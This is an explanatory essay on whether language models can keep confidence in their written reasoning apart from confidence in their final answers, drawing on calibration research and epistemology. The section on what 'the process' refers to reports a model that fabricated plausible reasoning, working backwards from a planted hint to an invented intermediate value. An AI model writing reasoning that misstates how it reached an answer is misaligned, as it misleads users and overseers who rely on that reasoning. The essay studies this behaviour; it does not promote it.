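# Confidence in reasoning and confidence in the conclusion: whether language models can keep them apart

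## What is the difference between trusting an argument and trusting its conclusion?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. A reader can ask how likely the answer is to be correct and how likely the reasoning is to be sound. These likelihoods can differ, because bad reasoning sometimes ends in a correct answer. Most experiments on whether language models can distinguish the two use mathematics, where a reader can check every step.

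An invalid method can give the right answer, even in simple arithmetic. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct because 16 goes into 64 four times. Striking out the 3s in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells the mistake as a story from a probability course for engineers in his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017).

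The trick works for exactly four proper fractions with two digits above and two below, which Weisstein lists in *Anomalous Cancellation* as 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If the numerator has digits *a* and *d* and the denominator has digits *d* and *b*, striking out both *d*s leaves *a*/*b*, which equals the original fraction only if 9*ab* + *bd* = 10*ad*. For 16/64, this gives 36 + 24 = 60, which is true. There are 360 proper fractions of this form without a zero, so the trick works about once in 90 tries, and striking out the digits doesn't check whether the equation holds. Someone who knows this should be certain that 16/64 is 1/4 but should not trust the student's method.

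### Four combinations

Reasoning can be valid or flawed, and an answer can be right or wrong.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid reasoning** | Dividing 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4 | Impossible, unless the answer key is mistaken |
| **Flawed reasoning** | Striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Striking out the threes in 13/34 to get 1/4 |

Logicians use "valid" in a narrower sense. They call an argument valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though its premises and conclusion are false. A valid argument with true premises is called "sound".

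In research on language models, the useful standard is closer to soundness than to logical validity. From here on, reasoning is valid if every step is correct given the problem and the earlier steps, and no needed step is missing. A solution that introduces a false fact is therefore flawed, even if the rest follows. But if a puzzle begins "suppose all toasters are made of gold," a solution may use that premise.

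On this definition, valid reasoning cannot reach a wrong answer, so the top right cell of the table is empty. In practice, a few solutions can end up in that cell because the answer key is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

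The bottom left cell holds what researchers call false positive solutions, in which the final answer is correct but the reasoning is flawed. People produce them too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examines 20,964 answers that students gave, with explanations, on a mathematics teaching platform. Expert raters found that about 60% were correct with sound reasoning, 38% were incorrect and showed a misconception, and the remaining 2% were correct with flawed reasoning. One student, asked for (−8) − (−5), explained that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3. The answer is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), which is 3.

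Two question types accounted for 71% of these cases. In both, a common mistake happened to give the right number for the values the question setter had picked. With different values, most of the false positives would have been ordinary wrong answers, even though the students' understanding would have been the same.

A flaw in an argument does not refute its conclusion, either. A teacher who spots the cancelled sixes learns that the student's working doesn't support 1/4, but this isn't evidence that 1/4 is wrong.

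### Two confidences and how researchers measure them

*Conclusion confidence* is the probability a model gives, in words or in its outputs, that its final answer is correct. *Reasoning confidence* is the probability it gives that its written reasoning is valid from start to finish. A well-informed judge would have 100% conclusion confidence and zero reasoning confidence in the example of the cancelled sixes.

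A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the question and everything it has written so far. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to do this without prompting (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*). These steps are the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

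Researchers measure confidence in three main ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) surveys. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a common prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The second is to look at the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. These can depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. When Kim and Kang scored identical answers after different lead-in text, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The third is to sample many answers to one question and count how many agree, on the intuition that a confident model gives stable answers.

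Researchers normally use all three methods to measure confidence in the answer. If every student in a class struck out the sixes, they would agree unanimously on 1/4. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the output probability of the option a model chose on multiple-choice questions, and the model's stated confidence in that option. Pawitan and Holmes (2024) titled their paper *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, but they also asked models about the answer: "what confidence score do you have in your answer?"

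A model's reasoning can still influence its stated confidence when that confidence is about the answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had models write their reasoning, then an answer, then a confidence, which they defined as the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The models could therefore use their reasoning when estimating that probability. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for eliciting confidence both before and after reasoning, also treats the later figure as confidence in the answer, with the reasoning as evidence. Models can use that evidence poorly. For example, *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models that write phrases such as "information is insufficient" in their reasoning and then give a wrong answer with high confidence.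 To measure confidence in the reasoning itself, a researcher would have to ask for something else, such as the probability that every step is correct.

There are two standard ways to grade a confidence score, whatever it refers to. One is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that claims made at 80% are true 80% of the time. It is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A perfect score is zero.

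*AUROC* measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with 70% accuracy that gives 70% confidence for every answer has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

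Current models have trouble on both counts, at least with reasoning problems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares models' confidence before and after they solve a problem. On logic questions, writing out the reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. Its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

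Developers also train separate models to score solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step, though what its scores mean depends on how its developers trained it.

### What "the process" refers to

So far "the reasoning" has meant written text. A model also performs "billions of computations" for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Those computations produce the answer, and the written reasoning may not describe them accurately.

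*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from question to answer. Information can pass from the prompt into the written reasoning and from there into the answer, or it can pass directly from the prompt to the answer. In the second case, the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer, however sensible it looks.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of the shortcut in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the model sometimes fabricated a plausible chain of reasoning towards an answer it had been given. The 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes an example in which researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The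 model worked backwards from the hint and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8, because that value would make the rest of the calculation come to 4.

A model's written reasoning can also be worse than the computation behind its answer. Models sometimes make a mistake in the text, correct it internally, and reach the right answer without mentioning the correction. A grader who marks that solution as flawed is right about the text, but the computation may have been sound. With a planted hint, the text might pass every check even though the model just copied the answer.

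Researchers disagree about how common this is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in the original version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. It also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying that the company's model reasons "like a human would". The article notes that results from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work on both sides. Models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but their written reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem, so the written steps of a hard derivation are better evidence about the computation than those of an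 easy one.

Reasoning confidence, as defined above, is about the text, which readers can see and experts can mark. The text can be valid or flawed regardless of what the model computed while writing it. Experiments that look inside a model provide evidence about that computation, and a result about either the text or the computation does not necessarily hold for the other.

### Testing whether a model separates the two

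Suppose a model writes 100 solutions, and experts then mark both the answers and the reasoning.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid reasoning** | 60 | 0 |
| **Flawed reasoning** | 15 | 25 |

Suppose a judge knows which answers are right and, without reading the reasoning, calls it valid whenever the answer is right. It will be correct about the 60 valid solutions and the 25 with wrong answers, so it will classify the reasoning correctly 85 times out of 100 while catching none of the 15 false positive solutions.

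A slightly more sophisticated judge can score even better, still without reading any of the working. Of the 75 solutions with right answers, 60 are valid, or 80%, so this judge reports a reasoning confidence of 80% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC over the whole set is good, at 0.81. Pairing each of the 60 valid solutions with each of the 40 flawed ones gives 2,400 pairs. In 1,500 of them the flawed solution has a wrong answer, and the judge ranks the pair correctly. In the other 900 both answers are right, so the scores tie and each pair counts as half, which brings the total to 1,950 out of 2,400. The judge even reports two different numbers for a right answer, 100% for the conclusion and 80% for the reasoning.

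Among the 75 right answers, the judge gives every solution the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any test of whether a model separates reasoning from conclusion therefore has to hold the correctness of the answer fixed. In this example, the wrong answers can't provide such a test because they all come with flawed reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from three leading models. Of these, 130 had the right answer and no error in the reasoning, 24 had the right answer but flawed reasoning, and 83 had the wrong answer. A judge that checked only answers would correctly classify 213 of the solutions (90%) as sound or flawed, but it would pass all 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning.

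The marks for reasoning are also less reliable than the marks for answers. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and AI models review the solutions independently. The two reviews agreed on whether the answer was correct 95.6% of the time, but on whether there was an error only 79.3% of the time. The lead author settled the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases that matter most. Their standard was also a little more lenient than the definition of valid reasoning used here, since they did not count a plausible claim as an error just for lacking a proof.

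Judging reasoning by its answer works well because a right or wrong answer is strong evidence about the reasoning behind it. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. They flagged an average of 0.17 fatal defects in solutions with right answers and 2.31 in solutions with wrong ones. A model with a high overall score for judging reasoning may therefore be doing little more than checking the answer.

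Overall scores have hidden a similar weakness in research on conclusion confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines how well certainty measures based on a model's token probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. One such measure had an overall AUROC of 0.799. But about 99% of the pairs used to calculate scores of this kind compare answers to different questions, and when the pairs were two attempts at the same question, the measure's AUROC was only 0.583. The measure was probably distinguishing easy questions from hard ones more than correct attempts from incorrect ones.

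A test of reasoning confidence has the same problem, even if it includes only correct answers. If flawed solutions are more common on hard questions, a model could score above 0.5 just by reporting less confidence when a question looks hard. The cleanest comparison is between validly reasoned and flawed solutions that reach the same correct answer to the same question.

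## What does a true conclusion lack when the reasoning behind it is bad?

A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes has a true belief, but few people would say he knows that the answer is 1/4. Philosophers who study knowledge disagree about what he is missing. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what a person needs besides a true belief to know something. Most philosophers think knowledge also requires justification, which roughly means good reasons, according to Rebus Community's open textbook *Epistemic Justification*.

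By the 1950s several philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In its first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he doesn't know it.

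Smith's logic is valid, because if Jones were going to get the job and had ten coins, the conclusion would have to be true. But Smith starts from a false belief, so his reasoning is flawed by the standard used here, which requires every step to be correct. He isn't to blame, since he had good evidence and drew the right inference from it, whereas the student used a method he had no reason to trust.

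### Knowledge that passes through a mistake

An obvious repair is to require that a person's reasoning contain no false steps. This is called the "no false lemmas" condition, a lemma being an intermediate conclusion. Michael Clark proposed a version in 1963, the year Gettier's paper appeared, and Gilbert Harman later defended another. Under this condition, Smith doesn't know because his reasoning relies on the false belief that Jones will get the job.

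The condition seems to rule out too much. Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted someone twice, and there are only 52 people. Most people would still say he knows he has enough handouts. In a similar example from Peter Klein, a man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday about an appointment on Monday. She told him on Thursday, but he surely knows about the appointment.

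In *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, Montminy replies that a true belief close to the false one is enough to justify the conclusion in these cases, so the knowledge doesn't depend on the false belief. One such true belief is that the secretary mentioned the appointment on some day. The person has good evidence for this weaker belief and already holds it, at least in the sense that he would agree to it if asked. Branden Fitelson had tried to strengthen Warfield's case with examples in which the person would not have known the conclusion without the false belief. Philosophers still disagree about whether the knowledge in such cases comes from the falsehood or exists despite it.

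Both sides accept that the speaker knows he has enough handouts. A strict grader would still have to mark his reasoning as flawed, because he counted 53 people when there were 52. His conclusion is well supported anyway, since an error of one doesn't matter when there are 48 spare handouts. If he had brought only 52, the same miscount would have led him to believe, wrongly, that someone would go without. Low confidence in the reasoning can therefore be correct even when the error is harmless, and a reader can't tell from it how much the conclusion depended on the faulty step.

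### Having good reasons and using them

Suppose the student who strikes out the sixes also knows his times tables. He knows that 4 × 16 is 64, which is a good reason to believe that 16/64 is 1/4, but he doesn't think of it. Epistemologists would say that he has *propositional* justification, meaning that good reasons for the belief are available to him. He lacks *doxastic* justification, which requires him to hold the belief because of those reasons.

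The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason, but that this isn't sufficient. A belief based on a good reason can still be unjustified if the person misuses that reason. Suppose the student writes "64 = 16 × 4" and then gets 1/4 by putting 1 over the last number on the line. He has started from a relevant fact and reached a true conclusion, but the same method would have given him 1/16 if he had written "64 = 4 × 16".

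Basing is harder to define. On causal theories, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief "in an appropriate way" (*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Causal theories need this qualification because a reason can cause a belief by accident. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so startled that he spills hot tea on himself, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for that belief.

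Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, sets out three alternative ways to judge whether a belief is based on a reason: whether the reason seems good to the person, whether the person would tend to revise or drop the belief after losing the reason, and what the person would say in defence of the belief.

These accounts can give different results for the same student. If asked to defend his answer, he would point to the crossed-out sixes. But suppose a teacher shows him that the trick fails on 13/34, and he is still sure that 16/64 is 1/4 because four sixteens are sixty-four. The test of what he would give up then suggests that his belief never depended on the sixes alone.

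If language models can be said to know things, a model could similarly know an answer but write a poor derivation of it. Some models, as described above, make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally without mentioning it. On a causal account, the answer is based on the internal computation, which may be sound, while on an account based on what someone would say, it is based on the flawed derivation. Reasoning confidence concerns the derivation in either case, so it can be low even when the model has a good basis for its answer.

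### Reliable methods

In 1979, Alvin Goldman offered an influential account of what makes a basis for belief good. On his view, called process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light qualifies, but wishful thinking doesn't. For reasoning, Goldman required only that the process usually produce true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs.

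Goldman's sense of reliability distinguishes Smith from the student. Smith's inference is perfectly reliable because it can't lead from a truth to a falsehood. The student's method usually gives a wrong value, even though it starts from a true belief about which digits appear in a fraction.

But how reliable the method is depends on how one describes it. "Striking out a shared digit" works about once in 90 tries. "Striking out a shared six" applies to 48 of the 360 fractions counted earlier and works for two of them, 16/64 and 26/65, or 1 in 24. "Striking out the sixes in 16/64" always works. "Doing schoolwork the way one remembers being taught" might be right most of the time. All of these describe what the student did, so a reliabilist must choose which one to rate before judging whether his belief is justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued this objection in detail in 1998 and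 called it the generality problem.

One reply is to use psychology to identify the procedure the person actually followed, and to rate that one. The student's procedure was probably to strike out any shared digit, which sounds like the right description. But a procedure is reliable or unreliable only over some range of problems, and psychology doesn't determine the range. In Imran and Bulathwela's study of school answers, a few common mistakes gave the right result every time on the numbers a question setter had chosen.

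Juan Comesaña suggested in 2006 that the basing relation could settle the matter. Every theory of justification needs to say what a belief is based on, so a reliabilist can rate the process of forming that belief on that basis. The simplest version has trouble with mathematics. Because 16/64 necessarily equals 1/4, any process of coming to believe this particular fact is perfectly reliable, including the student's. To avoid that result, the reliabilist has to define the process so that it covers other fractions too, which brings back the question of which ones.

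### Whether good reasoning adds anything to a true belief

Reliabilism also makes it puzzling why anyone should care how a true belief came about. Linda Zagzebski compared a true belief to a cup of espresso. A reliable machine is valuable because it makes good espresso, but a good cup tastes no better for having come from one. If good reasoning is valuable only because it tends to lead to true beliefs, then a true belief reached by good reasoning seems no better than the same belief reached by luck. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth seems to swamp the value of the method. Socrates raises an early form of it in the *Meno*, noting that a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge will.

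Socrates himself answers that knowledge is more stable than true opinion. Someone who has worked out the route will keep going when the road seems to turn the wrong way, while someone who only guessed it correctly may give up the opinion. This is plausible for the student, who might drop the belief when a classmate objects, but a stubborn person can keep believing a lucky guess for life.

Goldman and Erik Olsson argued in 2009 that a true belief from a reliable method is worth more because it indicates that further true beliefs are likely to follow. The person will probably meet similar problems and use the same method again. Their argument fits the student well, since he gets 16/64 right but will probably get the next fraction wrong. The extra value depends on circumstances, though, and if he never sees another fraction, his method will have done him no harm.

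Other philosophers deny that good reasoning matters only as a route to the truth. Ernest Sosa compared a believer to an archer. A shot that hits the target through skill is a better performance than one that hits it because of a gust of wind. On this view, the student's answer is true but isn't his achievement. A critic can grant that and still ask why the achievement should matter to someone who only needs the value of 16/64.

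One can also accept that a true belief lacks nothing, even when the reasoning behind it is bad. This is easier to accept when we already know the belief is true. Someone who doesn't know has to use the reasoning as evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the reasoning is good.

### What a flaw takes away

Discovering a flaw in an argument can remove the justification for believing its conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock called new information that removes the justification for a belief a defeater, and he distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An *undercutting* defeater "attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion" (Pollock, quoted in Christensen 2010, *Higher-Order Evidence*). Suppose a wall looks red. If the painter says she painted it white, her testimony rebuts the belief that it is red. If someone points out that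 a red lamp is shining on the wall, this undercuts the belief, because a white wall would also look red under the lamp.

Finding a bad step in a solution removes the support that solution gave the answer. The student who learns that he can't strike out digits has lost his reason for believing 1/4, so his confidence should fall to whatever his other evidence supports. If he knows his times tables, it needn't fall at all. If he has no other evidence, it should fall a long way, but only because a fraction could have many values and nothing now favours 1/4 over the rest.

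Someone who learns about the red lamp can still say that it was reasonable to believe the wall was red before finding out, but the student who discovers a bad step in his reasoning has to admit that his belief was never justified. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) treats this retroactive effect as typical of *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about the quality of one's own thinking. She adds that such evidence may have some rebutting force, since a belief's origin in a flawed process may be weak evidence that it is false.

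### Doubting one's own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is puzzling when the reasoning it casts doubt on is sound. Christensen imagines volunteering to test a drug that makes 80% of people get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. Before taking any pills, he tries a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what follows? He confidently and correctly answers that Ferdinand isn't a bull. Then the experimenters tell him that his coffee contained the drug.

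Christensen thinks his confidence should drop sharply, even if he is among the 20% of people the drug doesn't affect. The facts of the puzzle still guarantee his answer, so he concludes that a person in this position has to set aside, or "bracket", good reasons. Otherwise he could argue that since his answer is obviously right, he must be immune, which is just what the drugged subjects say. A friend who knows about the coffee but hasn't drunk any can go on trusting the same proof.

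The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out the main responses using an example. Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps give 99% support to one answer or the other, but she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, and the evidence does support that answer. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude get it right only half the time.

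| Response | Confidence that the fuel will last | Confidence that her evidence supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the altitude (the "steadfast" view) | 99% | High |
| Keep the two questions apart ("level-splitting") | 99% | About 50% |
| Let the doubt reach the conclusion ("higher-order defeat") | About 50% | About 50% |

On the level-splitting view, the gauges are evidence about the fuel, and the altitude is evidence about Aisha's thinking. But this leaves her sure of a conclusion while doubting that she has good evidence for it. Philosophers call this combination *epistemic akrasia*, after the Greek word for acting against one's own judgment.

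Horowitz (2014) argues in *Evidence as a guide to truth* that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it, because this would justify bad reasoning and irrational action. Aisha would bet heavily that the fuel will last but bet little that her evidence supports this, even though that evidence is all she has to go on. The problem gets worse if she makes ten such calculations and is 99% sure of each answer. She can then count about ten successes and conclude that altitude doesn't affect her, since a pilot who is right half the time would get all ten right only about once in a thousand sets of ten. She would have reached this conclusion without checking any answer independently.

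Lasonen-Aarnio raises a different problem for the view that doubt about the reasoning should extend to the conclusion. Under one rule, Aisha should believe what her evidence supports. Under another, she should give up beliefs that probably came from faulty thinking. When the two conflict, she needs a third rule to decide which takes priority. But she could also have evidence that she is applying the third rule badly, and then she would need a fourth. Either the rules go on forever, or some rule holds no matter how much evidence she has that she is misapplying it. If one rule can hold despite such evidence, it is unclear why the first shouldn't.

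Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it isn't. She still thinks others can fairly criticise Aisha, the pilot, for ignoring the risk of hypoxia. Even if this particular belief fits her evidence, ignoring that risk shows a habit of mind that will often lead her into error.

In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio extends the argument beyond cases of impaired thinking. Evidence can mislead people about almost anything, including what their evidence supports, so if rational people always follow their evidence, some of them will end up with akratic beliefs. Another theory of rationality doesn't help much, because nearly any theory that allows reasonable people to make mistakes also allows mistakes about what the theory permits.

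Christensen once counted akratic beliefs as irrational but later accepted some of them. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* contrasts two people. One is Anya, a doctor who has been awake for 30 hours and has miscalculated doses before when tired. If she doubts that her confidence in a dose is rational, she should also doubt the dose.

Berto has taken pills that he believes make people almost always misjudge whether an argument is valid. An argument seems valid to him, so he concludes that it is probably invalid. The pills were a placebo, and the argument is valid.

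Berto also correctly believes that the rational response in his position is to assess the argument properly and then reverse the verdict to allow for the drug. A rational person who did this with an invalid argument would call it valid. Since Berto thinks the argument in front of him is invalid, he has to conclude that his own belief is irrational. But this gives him no reason to change his mind. He expects rational beliefs to be wrong in his situation, so being irrational would be a sign that he is right.

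The difference between Anya and Berto seems to me a matter of whether the doubt about rationality is also a reason to expect error.

Anya's tiredness is a reason to doubt her dose as well as her reasoning, because tired doctors who reason badly also tend to get the dose wrong. A student who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, and doubts that method, isn't akratic if he also knows his times tables. His evidence as a whole still supports 1/4, so every view in this dispute allows him to be fully confident in the answer with no confidence in the working. The views differ only when the doubtful reasoning is all a person has.

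### A notation for reasons

Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov developed from his work on mathematical proofs in the 1990s, represents a reason separately from the claim it supports. The usual logics of knowledge have a symbol for "it is known that *F*", which leaves out how anyone knows it. Justification logic instead uses *t*:*F*, read as "*t* is a reason for *F*". The same claim can have several reasons, each with its own label.

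Reasons combine according to fixed rules. If *s* is a reason for "if *F* then *G*", and *t* is a reason for *F*, then *s*·*t* is a reason for *G*. Let *F* be "64 is 4 × 16" and *G* be "16/64 is 1/4". Then *t* comes from the times tables, *s* comes from the rule for simplifying fractions, and *s*·*t* is the proper derivation of *G*. Now let *c* be the striking out of the sixes in 16/64. Denying *c*:*G* means that *c* isn't a reason for *G*. It doesn't imply that *G* is false, and *s*·*t* is still a reason for *G*.

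Artemov used the notation to analyse an example from Bertrand Russell. A man believes that the late prime minister's surname began with B because he thinks the prime minister was Balfour. It was actually Campbell-Bannerman, whom Russell counted under B. Here *B* is the claim, *w* is the man's bad reason, and *r* is a good reason. The statement "if *w*:*B*, then *B*" means that the claim is true if *w* is offered for it. Because *B* is true, this statement holds for *w* just as the matching statement holds for *r*. The two differ only in how they are derived, since the proof for *w* has to rely on *r*.

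The basic system cannot represent defeaters, because nothing a person learns later can stop *t* from being a reason for *F*. It also treats reasons as all or nothing. In 2015, Ioannis Kokkinis and colleagues added probabilities, which can apply to *F* or to *t*:*F*, the claim that *t* is a reason for *F*. Someone who knows the times tables can then give *G* a probability of 1 and *c*:*G* a probability of 0 without contradiction.

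## How far can the two confidences rationally differ?

In the example of the cancelled sixes, the two confidences differ as much as possible, with 100% confidence in the conclusion and 0% in the reasoning. Usually a judge is unsure of both, and then only some pairs of confidences are consistent with each other.

Let V stand for "the reasoning is valid" and C for "the conclusion is correct". P(V) is then reasoning confidence and P(C) is conclusion confidence. A correct conclusion has either valid or flawed reasoning behind it, and adding the chances of these two cases gives the formula of total probability:

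P(C) = P(V) × P(C | V) + P(not V) × P(C | not V)

The vertical bar means "given". If the premises are true, P(C | V) is 1, because valid reasoning from true premises can't reach a wrong answer. P(C | not V) is the chance that the answer is right when the reasoning is flawed.

Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a solution is valid and thinks most flaws in such solutions are slips that leave the answer intact, so the fallback (the probability that the answer is right if the solution is flawed) is 0.8. The judge's confidence in the conclusion should then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. With the same 70% confidence in the reasoning, but a belief that a flaw would leave the answer no better than a guess among four options, the fallback is 0.25 and confidence in the conclusion should be only 0.775.

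The formula also applies to Aisha, the pilot working out at high altitude whether her fuel will last. Pilots get this calculation right half the time. If she got it right, her answer has a 99% chance of being true. If she got it wrong, her gauges and maps support the opposite answer, and hers has a 1% chance. Overall, her answer has a 50% chance of being true, which is half of 99% plus half of 1%. Because her fallback is very poor, doubt about her reasoning carries over almost completely to her conclusion. None of that doubt carries over for the student who knows his times tables, because his fallback is perfect.

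A defender of level-splitting would reply that Aisha's evidence already determines which answer it supports, so an ideal reasoner wouldn't be 50% unsure about that. The same is true of mathematics in general, since a proof is either valid or not, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. But the probabilities used here describe a judge who makes mistakes. The formula requires only that the judge's probabilities be consistent with each other, which is possible even if the judge can't tell whether a given proof works.

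### A test of coherence

When the premises are certain, P(C | V) is 1, and subtracting P(V) from both sides leaves

P(C) − P(V) = P(not V) × P(C | not V)

Because the right-hand side can't be negative, confidence in the conclusion can exceed confidence in the reasoning but can't fall below it. If a model gives its reasoning an 80% chance of being valid and its answer a 60% chance of being correct, the two estimates are inconsistent, because the answer is correct whenever the reasoning is valid.

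The right-hand side is also the probability of a false positive solution, so the gap between the two confidences should match how often such solutions occur. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 65% had the right answer and 55% had the right answer with no error in the reasoning. The 24 false positives account for the difference of ten percentage points.

The two confidences together also imply a value for the fallback. If a model reports 90% for its answer and 60% for its reasoning, the implied fallback is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, meaning that three quarters of flawed solutions like this one should end in the right answer. Among the physics solutions, 107 had flawed reasoning or a wrong answer, and only 24 of those (22%) reached the right answer. A model that reported 90% and 60% for every physics solution would be coherent, but at least one of its numbers would be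 far off.

The test is easy to pass. A model that repeats one number for both questions always passes, and so does the judge described earlier, who reports 100% for every right answer and 80% for the reasoning behind it without reading any of the working. A failure is more informative because it shows that at least one of the model's two numbers is not the confidence it is supposed to be.

### Doubtful premises

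Suppose a nurse reads on a chart that a patient weighs 70 kg, and the drug requires 2 mg per kilogram. She calculates 140 mg and is 99% sure of the arithmetic. But one in ten charts on this ward lists the wrong weight, and if the weight is wrong, so is the dose. Her confidence in the dose should be about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%, which is lower than her confidence in the reasoning. The formula still holds, with P(C | V) now 0.9 instead of 1.

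Confidence in the dose still has a lower limit. The dose is right whenever the arithmetic is valid and the chart is accurate, and the chance of both is at least 0.99 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.89, even if the two kinds of error are related. In general, conclusion confidence can't fall below reasoning confidence by more than the chance that a premise is false.

The strict test suits mathematics problems because their premises are fixed. Applying it unchanged to medical, legal or historical questions would be a mistake, because a model might follow a document perfectly and still doubt what the document says. Even in mathematics and physics, "correct" may mean "matches the answer key". Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found bad official answers to 16 of them, so a solver who never made a mistake would be expected to match the key on only about 84% of those questions.

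### Long arguments

An argument with ten steps is valid only if all ten are correct. If each has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that the argument is valid is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A longer argument needs more reliable steps to have the same chance of being valid.

| Chance that each step is correct | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
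| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Errors often aren't independent. A student who misremembers a formula will misuse it wherever it comes up, so the mistakes cluster in a few solutions. If the steps all fail together or not at all, a ten-step argument whose steps are each 95% likely to be correct is valid 95% of the time. If no two errors occur in the same solution, it is valid 50% of the time. The step probabilities alone therefore allow anything from 50% to 95%. To get the right product without assuming independence, a judge has to estimate how likely each step is to be correct given that all the earlier ones were.

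Even that product doesn't account for missing steps. Reasoning is valid only if it includes every step it needs, and a judge who scores only the written steps doesn't check for that.

Adding a second derivation to a solution can make its reasoning less likely to be entirely valid but its conclusion more likely to be true. Suppose a solution derives its answer twice, by independent methods that are each valid 60% of the time. Compared with a single derivation, the chance that all the reasoning is valid falls from 60% to 36%, while the chance that at least one derivation is valid rises from 60% to 84%.

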